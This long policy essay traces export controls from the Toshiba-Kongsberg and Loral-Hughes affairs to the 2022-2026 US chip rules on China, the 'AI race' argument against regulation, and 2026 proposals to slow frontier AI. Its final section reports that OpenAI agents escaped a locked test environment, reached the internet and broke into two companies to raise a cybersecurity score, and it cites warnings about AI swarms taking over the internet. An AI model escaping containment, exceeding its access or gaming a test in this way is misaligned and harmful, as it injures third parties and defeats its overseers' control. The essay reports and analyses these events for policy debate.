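Toshiba defended itself mainly through its American customers. IBM, Xerox, Honeywell and hundreds of smaller firms bought its parts, and they told Congress that the ban would hurt them more than Toshiba, which earned only about a tenth of its revenue in the United States. The Reagan administration opposed the sanctions too. According to the Reagan Library (1987), the president said in September that the problem was broader than the firms Congress wanted to punish. The final sanctions, in *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988), barred four companies in the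 two groups from government contracts for three years, with exceptions. The import ban covered only Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, so Toshiba's televisions and laptops stayed on sale. Japan had already imposed a one-year ban on Toshiba Machine's trade with communist countries.

Japan also rewrote its export law to allow prison sentences of up to five years and give prosecutors five years instead of three to bring a case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, the old time limit had expired before prosecutors could charge anyone with selling the machines, so a Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives of supplying parts and software. The court fined the company about $15,700 and suspended both prison sentences.

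### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

The companies had certainly broken the rules, but the damage is much harder to establish. Some American politicians said the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. Nobody can have known what this would cost the US Navy, as estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

Wicken gives several reasons for doubt. A nuclear submarine's machinery, hull and propeller all make noise, and many specialists thought the machinery was the loudest. Soviet submarines had been growing quieter since the late 1960s. Soviet scientists had published important work on propellers between 1969 and 1974, and specialists in Norway and the United States believed Soviet workers could finish a quiet propeller by hand, as American yards still largely did. A Soviet spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, had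 also told Moscow how the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines.

The timing partly supports both sides. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, one American official said that "the submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in." But the machines arrived in 1983 and 1984, and the quieter Sierra and Akula classes appeared in 1984 and 1985, so their designers must have started work well before the machines came. The most defensible claim, which the Norwegian government made, was that the machines let the Soviets produce good propellers faster for a fleet of about 300 submarines. That was a military gain, but far smaller than the one Congress was angry about.

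Washington continued to make agreements with Moscow despite the scandal. Reagan signed the INF Treaty less than six months after the Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products, and most of the same senators approved the treaty the following May. CoCom lasted until March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Loral, Hughes and the Cox committee

By then the argument was about China. In 1988 the Reagan administration had decided to let cheaper Chinese rockets launch American satellites. Congress restricted the launches after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but presidents could waive the restrictions. In 1996 Bill Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so their export was treated as trade rather than as an arms sale.

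In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers would not cover further launches until outsiders had reviewed the Chinese investigation, so Loral chaired a review committee that included its competitor Hughes. The two companies allegedly shared the findings with China without the American government's approval. According to Kan (2003), in *China*, a report for Congress, the Long March rockets and China's intercontinental missiles came from the same family, so advice that made the rockets more reliable could also improve the missiles.

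Loral replied that the Chinese had found the fault themselves, a bad solder joint in the wiring, and that its committee had merely agreed. China lost rockets in 1992, 1995 and 1996, then reported 27 successful launches in a row by the end of 2002. The accusation would explain that record, but so would Chinese engineers becoming more careful under pressure from insurers. At least three classified studies reportedly concluded that the episode had harmed American security. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003.

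The affair became a question of loyalty after The New York Times reported in April 1998 that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for launch in China that February, reportedly over the department's strong objections, and Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. Republicans could therefore suggest that Clinton had sold missile secrets for campaign money, a claim Kan reports as an allegation.

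The House set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. It approved its report unanimously on 30 December 1998 and published a declassified version the following May. The report gave a chapter each to Hughes, Loral and the insurers, but the theft of nuclear warhead designs got most of the attention. Scholars at Stanford University published a rebuttal later in 1999 that accused the committee of factual errors and inflammatory language. The rebuttal made little difference to satellites, because Congress had already ordered them back to State Department licensing in the 1998 defence bill, months before the committee finished. The transfer took effect on 15 March 1999 (Bureau of Export Administration, *2000 Foreign Policy Report*, 2000).

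### What the satellite rules cost

Satellite makers now needed munitions licenses even to sell to allies, and they made a bolder argument, that the rules were helping foreign competitors grow. From 2002 the French company Alcatel advertised satellites that had no American parts and so were not subject to the American rules. An Air Force study in 2007 found that the American share of the world satellite market had fallen from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. Companies told its researchers that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The Space Review gave different figures, a fall from 83 percent to 50 percent, and noted that Chinese operators had stopped buying satellites subject to the American rules.

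*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020) shows that the fall in American market share is weaker evidence than it looks. The industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order, so a satellite launched in 2002 was probably ordered by 1999, when the stricter rules were only beginning. The collapse of the telecommunications boom also wiped out several American customers in those years. The American share had recovered by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force. State Department investigators found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite contained American parts whose suppliers had failed to get licenses.

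Even so, the argument worked politically. Robert Gates, the secretary of defence, took it up in 2010, which made it hard to dismiss as an industry complaint. The Departments of Defense and State (2012) concluded in their *Final Report to Congress* that two types of satellite did not need to be on the munitions list. Congress changed the law in the defence bill for 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department licensing in November 2014.

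Reformers had to leave China out. One space executive had said in 2010 that they would have to "completely take China off the table," and Congress kept the ban on sending China any American satellite or component. Legislators could then vote for looser rules without seeming to help Beijing, roughly as side payments had made it easier to vote for treaties. It is unclear whether the ban slowed China's space programme. China launched its first navigation satellite in 2000 and went on to build a complete rival to GPS.

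### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

Training a frontier AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department required licenses, which it did not intend to grant, to sell the most powerful of these chips to China. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips and barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

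The rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both a performance score and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. The score is the number of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia continued selling chips with the same score by slowing the links between them. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-speed criterion, so a high score alone was enough to restrict a chip. Nvidia then designed a new chip, the H20, with a low score but fast memory, which made it good at running models that had already been trained.

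| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Washington barred it in October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992, with slower links | Legal until the October 2023 rule |
| H100 | About 15,800 | Washington barred it in October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800, with slower links | Legal until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | Needed a license from April 2025; Washington agreed to grant them that summer |
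| H200 | About 15,800, with more memory than the H100 | Washington agreed to license it in December 2025 |

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. Its "diffusion" rule left eighteen close partners almost unrestricted, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the ban on China. Nvidia and Microsoft objected that countries under a cap would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration agreed and announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule.

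Policy on the H20 reversed faster. In April 2025 the administration required a license for it, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, officials said they would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the goal was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack." Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

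On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to China, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 was more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the export rules' performance score. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued terms that limited the volume of sales and required testing in the United States. Beijing again held buyers back, at least at first.

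Congress was more consistent. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but the final law left this out. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control remote access to chips, and its Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for another that would let Congress block chip sales as it can block arms sales. These margins resemble that of the Toshiba vote. But the president decides on licenses and can veto a bill to tighten them. The 34 senators needed to defeat a treaty with a rival could also sustain that veto, protecting a president who wants to sell to one. In December 2026 Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in another defence bill, and The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval.

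The administration itself closed one gap in the controls. A Chinese company that rents time on Nvidia chips in, say, Malaysia imports nothing, so the older rules did not apply to it. In November 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster described a rule, in effect from 19 November, that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

### Whether sales arm China

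Supporters of the controls charge that American chips are what China most lacks and that selling them would help China overtake the United States. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compared the decision to allow H200 chip sales to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Later that year he called for both chip controls and a slowdown in frontier AI.

The evidence that China is short of chips is strong, and some of it comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. Nvidia makes millions a year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who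 had worked on the controls in the Biden White House, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei was producing about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia, and that this would fall to about 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap in data centres. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, so the shortage is in chips. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas computing.

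The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and at the end of 2026 they were still some months behind. A follower needs less computing power than a leader because it can copy methods that others discovered, so the narrow gap does not prove opponents' claim that the controls have failed. Some Chinese companies also trained their models on the outputs of American ones. One American official told Reuters that this practice, called distillation, was the main reason for the narrow gap. DeepSeek trained the model that startled investors in January 2025 on H800s, chips that had been legal to buy, so its success is little evidence of what happens once the supply stops. The controls have probably limited how many people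 Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run more than they have limited the quality of their best model.

### Whether bans build up Huawei

Huang replied that the controls themselves help China. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. In his account, a ban gives Huawei a protected market and the money to improve, Chinese programmers learn to write for its chips, and Huawei eventually sells the chips and software together to other countries. The satellite makers had made much the same argument about Alcatel.

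This has partly happened. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Chinese companies had little reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips while they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

Selling more chips to China may delay Huawei's rise less than Nvidia suggests, because Beijing set out to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund in 2014 and adopted an industrial plan in 2015, and when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, Chinese regulators told companies not to depend on it. Huawei also needs more than customers to expand. Its manufacturers lack the most advanced chipmaking machines, which the Dutch company ASML has never been allowed to sell to China. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Huawei relied for a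 time on more than two million chip parts that Taiwan's TSMC made for it through an intermediary. Nvidia's argument is weaker when a ban covers the machines and memory needed for a domestic replacement as well as the chips themselves.

The disagreement is partly about time, because a ban reduces China's computing power now but may give it a stronger chip industry in ten years. People who expect the most important advances in AI within a few years give more weight to the lost computing power, and people who expect a long commercial contest give more weight to the stronger industry. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the longer view, and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, has an interest in the shorter one, but these interests do not make their arguments wrong.

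### Controls on a rival and agreements with it

The Chinese government treats the chip controls as an attempt to hold the country back. It accused Washington of abusing export controls in October 2022 and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December. In October 2023, a day after the second round of chip rules, it published a Global AI Governance Initiative that supports international cooperation on AI risks and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures." When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese side protested against the restrictions.

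This gives Chinese critics their own version of the relative-gains charge. If both countries agreed to stop adding computing power, the United States would keep a lead of about fourteen to one, if the two largest sites are a fair guide. They could then call the agreement an export ban that Beijing had been talked into signing. Japan's naval officers made a similar complaint about a much smaller gap in 1930.

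Beijing has also retaliated. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted the memory that AI chips use, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals important in electronics. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths. It suspended them after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month and Washington suspended a rule of its own. A government can thus bargain with its controls, but if it gives them up, it loses whatever protection they provided.

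The chip controls have not prevented talks. China signed a joint declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England two weeks after the October 2023 rules. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. But none of these agreements limited what either country could build. The Soviet Union accepted such limits while CoCom's embargo was in force. That embargo, however, covered a long list of goods that Moscow wanted, whereas the current controls withhold chips, which an agreement on frontier AI would probably have to count.

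## The China argument against AI rules, 2018 to mid-2026

Unlike export controls, most proposed AI rules bind only a country's own companies. Opponents therefore argue that China will overtake the United States, because American companies will slow down to run tests and file reports while Chinese companies press ahead.

### From Facebook to the pause letter

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' data. His notes, quoted in Abiri (2025), *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, included the arguments that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. He also told senators that if they restricted technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors," according to Transformer's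 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

The same fear was also used to argue for government spending. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was a sales pitch.

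In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said a pause would "simply benefit China." That July Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee of grave threats from AI within two or three years. But he argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values."

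The objection that a pause would help China was fair, because the letter offered no way to hold Chinese companies to it. But Chinese companies took roughly a year to match GPT-4, so a six-month pause, which no laboratory adopted, would have shortened the American lead without ending it.

Some witnesses at the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 used the rivalry with China to make a different argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes one who cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place." This warning is hard to reconcile with the charge that rules would help China overtake the United States, which depends on Beijing leaving its companies alone.

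### The defeat of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

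Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI," Transformer reports. OpenAI also opposed the bill, saying that the federal government should set rules that affect national security. Elon Musk supported it, and after it was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not mention China, but he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor has good reason to worry about companies leaving regardless of what China does, so the veto is weak evidence that the China argument works.

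### Ninety-nine votes to one

The industry's allies in Congress then tried to stop state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to Abiri, supporters of the ban warned that the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, had said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation."

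On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the defeat, since the outcome had looked close until the night before, when a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, collapsed. Cruz himself then voted to remove the ban.

Several things weakened the charge. The ban would have overridden state laws protecting children and, in Tennessee, musicians whose voices AI can copy, and few people believed that such laws helped Beijing. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Some of the ban's leading opponents were also hawks on China. The charge was implausible against Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had introduced a bill that January to cut off American cooperation with China on AI.

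President Trump soon revived the argument, writing in November that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Congress left a ban on state AI laws out of that year's defence bill too, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court.

### The state laws that passed

By then California had a law, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its audits and its broad duty to prevent catastrophic harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

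These laws succeeded partly because they required little of companies. A company can publish a framework without delaying a model, so opponents had little basis for arguing that the laws would help China overtake the United States. Legislators had in effect conceded much of that argument when they drafted the laws. But Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which, according to Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. SB 1047, which failed in 2024, had contained a similar requirement.

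The industry kept using the argument. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

### The order Trump put off

On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order setting up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The White House called it off about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington, Lawfare reports. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

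Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, had all spoken to him in the preceding day. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) says Sacks believes the United States may be in an existential race with China. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build competing models. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, OpenAI supported the order, which would not have created a licensing system.

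Trump publicly gave China as his reason, but it may not have been the main one. A source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The government cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). BitsMinds' *Trump Pulls AI Safety Executive Order at the Last Minute* (2026) put the review period in the May draft at 90 days. If that is right, the opponents cut the review period by two-thirds while delaying the order by only twelve days.

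### The refusal of international bodies

International rules would bind China as well, but American officials rejected those too. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and cautioned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes. The United States did not sign the summit's declaration, though China did.

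On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. He mainly appealed to national sovereignty. But two months earlier Beijing had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which made it easier to present any international AI body as a Chinese project.

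In August 2025 the General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, neither of which had the power to limit anyone. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. This opposition did not stop the panel, but it made binding limits less likely, since these would need the consent of the United States, which had the most advanced models.

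Abiri argues that the United States and China weaken international efforts to regulate AI in the same way. American officials say authoritarian governments would cheat on a cap on frontier models, and Chinese officials resist any framework that might contain their country's progress. The only firm commitment in the 2023 Bletchley declaration was to meet again.

### How the argument works in both countries

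Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice." It assumes that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that arriving first increases security more than hasty deployment reduces it.

Abiri finds a milder version in China, where Xi Jinping has urged officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. When regulators completed their rules for generative AI in July 2023, they dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values." A race can make Beijing relax some safety procedures without loosening political control. Abiri admits that the evidence on China is more circumstantial, because the government does not debate its rules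 in public.

American opponents of regulation often overlook the rules China still has. In January 2025 Sacks said that President Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his AI order without asking whether China would do the same. "Obviously not," he added. But China already had binding rules, and its regulators had held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed it. Biden's order mainly required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and share safety test results.

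The American rhetoric also affects the Chinese debate. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published a plan that opened by announcing a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Chinese advocates of restraint therefore also face the charge of helping a rival get ahead.

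### Who tells the story and who gains

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concluded in a 2025 paper that the story that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." In April 2026 he and three co-authors published a study of how technology companies and their allies had used that story. One of the co-authors summarised the study in Transformer.

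They describe two groups that used the same story to argue for opposite policies. Under Biden, researchers, foundations and Anthropic used it to support chip controls. Under Trump, investors and other companies have used it to oppose regulation, and Sacks and Nvidia have used it to defend selling chips abroad. In its 2025 proposals to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

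Some who made the China argument have benefited. Palantir, a defence software company whose chief executive has warned that America must dominate AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a widely read essay on beating China, founded an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. But some who made the argument clearly believed it. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for research groups that shaped Biden's chip policy.

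The loyalty charge has also appeared. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

### Whether China is racing

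The case that China is racing starts with its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths" towards it. Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones despite the chip controls. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an American "Manhattan Project" to reach AGI first.

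One objection to the China argument is that Beijing does not appear to be racing to build AGI. Transformer notes that China's most detailed AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a national push for AGI would probably require. Abiri cites figures showing that American companies attracted about $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but warns that American claims that it is racing could provoke it to start.

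The second case is stronger on present policy, but it does not refute the charge that China would overtake the United States. Chinese companies can overtake American ones without a state plan for superintelligence if they keep working while the Americans stop. Beijing could also change course faster than a treaty or law could be changed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, describes Beijing's strategy as following closely and trying to win on applications, such as factories, robots and drones, where China is strongest.

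### What safety rules would cost

Astral Codex Ten, which favours safety rules, estimated their cost. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test frontier models, had annual budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million. The essay allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work, which is a tenth of a percent of the $25 billion that training the next generation of models was likely to cost at a minimum. People at AI companies thought that staff time, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1 percent, and the essay added another 1 percent for a future round of rules on audits and chip tracking.

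The table applies such costs to the tenfold American lead in computing power that the essay assumed. The third row uses the essay's pessimistic case, in which there are ten rules and each costs ten times as much as expected. The last row shows a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for computing power added in 2026 if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China.

| Policy | American computing power as a multiple of China's |
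|---|---|
| No new safety rules | 10 |
| Safety rules that add 2 percent to training costs | 9.8 |
| Ten rules that each add 10 percent | 5 |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 |

The estimates are rough, but the safety rules could cost many times more than expected and still reduce the US lead over China less than the chip sales would. Sacks nevertheless opposed the rules and supported the sales.

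Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed innovation, but the evidence comes mostly from other industries. For instance, British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15 percent more money. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules are costly, as American banks found after the financial crisis. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar concession about Colorado's 2024 AI law, which requires impact assessments from schools, hospitals and employers that use AI in important decisions. Rules like that could slow the adoption of AI, the area where China hopes to win.

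The charge is more convincing when it is about lost time. With a lead of about seven months, a mandatory 90-day wait before each new model would use up more than a third of the lead, and a 30-day wait about a seventh. A wait before public release would reduce the lead less than a wait before training, because a company could keep using the model internally to build the next one. Amodei's testimony was about a pause in development, which would reduce the lead more.

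Abiri's evidence on the American lead over China supports both sides. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. American safety laws did not cause the fall, since none of the main ones was in force, but a month's delay matters more when a country's lead is small.

The strongest version of the charge assumes that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting argument the dominance doctrine. In this doctrine, once AI systems drive their own progress, the leader pulls away faster every month and its rivals never catch up. The leader could then develop weapons that disable every rival's defences, perhaps including nuclear forces. On this view, even a 1 percent cost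 might matter. The argument is less speculative than it was in 2023, because AI already writes much of the leading companies' code.

The same assumption also increases the danger that the rules address. If AI improves itself that quickly, people will have less time to notice that a system is pursuing goals they did not give it, and Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave both countries less time to solve the problem. If the United States lost control of AI, it would lose its lead along with everything else. Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win, partly agrees. He argues that a healthy lead is valuable because the leader can give up some of it to make AI safe.

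### What the public says

Voters have been more willing than the White House to accept slower AI progress. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred faster development. Most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and evidently saw no conflict between the two aims. In a May 2026 poll reported by BitsMinds, 79 percent of Republican voters backed government safety testing, though the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for such rules.

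These polls did not test how people respond when told that a rule would help China. In the closest experiment, in 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave American adults different arguments about an AI arms race with China. People who read about the dangers of a race agreed more strongly with cooperating with China than with spending more on military AI. Across the whole sample, support for one policy was almost uncorrelated with support for the other. But the experiment asked about military spending, and an opponent of a safety law would make a sharper argument, in an advertisement naming the law and the politician who voted for it.

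## The proposals to slow frontier AI, July to December 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most Americans who warned that AI rules would help China worked for AI companies or invested in them. Then employees of those companies began asking for ways to slow AI development, and some of their chief executives followed. Critics in Washington said a slowdown would help China, while critics in Beijing said it would help the United States.

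### The July letter

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training its models. He later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

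A week later 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier," as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was among them. By the next day the number of signers had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers asked the American government to support work with other countries on tools that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one.

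It was hard to argue that this request would let China overtake the United States, because nobody would slow down until the tools existed and the effort was to be international. The signers were trying to escape what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down but would lose ground by slowing down alone, and countries face the same dilemma.

In May, after Donald Trump visited China, the Chinese Foreign Ministry had already confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race. At the end of August, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster wrote that the United States must first prove that its AI companies were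 subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

### Amodei's three steps

In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future," as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported. The warning spread widely, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down.

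Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing frontier AI. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, the OpenAI agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective," attacking targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely.

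Amodei had told senators in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. He now wrote that a pause had made little sense then because the models were too weak to be worth studying for these dangers. Current models could teach researchers a great deal, and an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

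1. Each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

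The first step would delay a company only a little. The second was the most exposed to the overtaking charge, since it would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei tried to answer the charge in advance by asking Washington to hold China back as well. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that the government "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China." He also wanted action against chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and the distillation of American models. He argued that with these measures companies could gain time without giving up the American lead.

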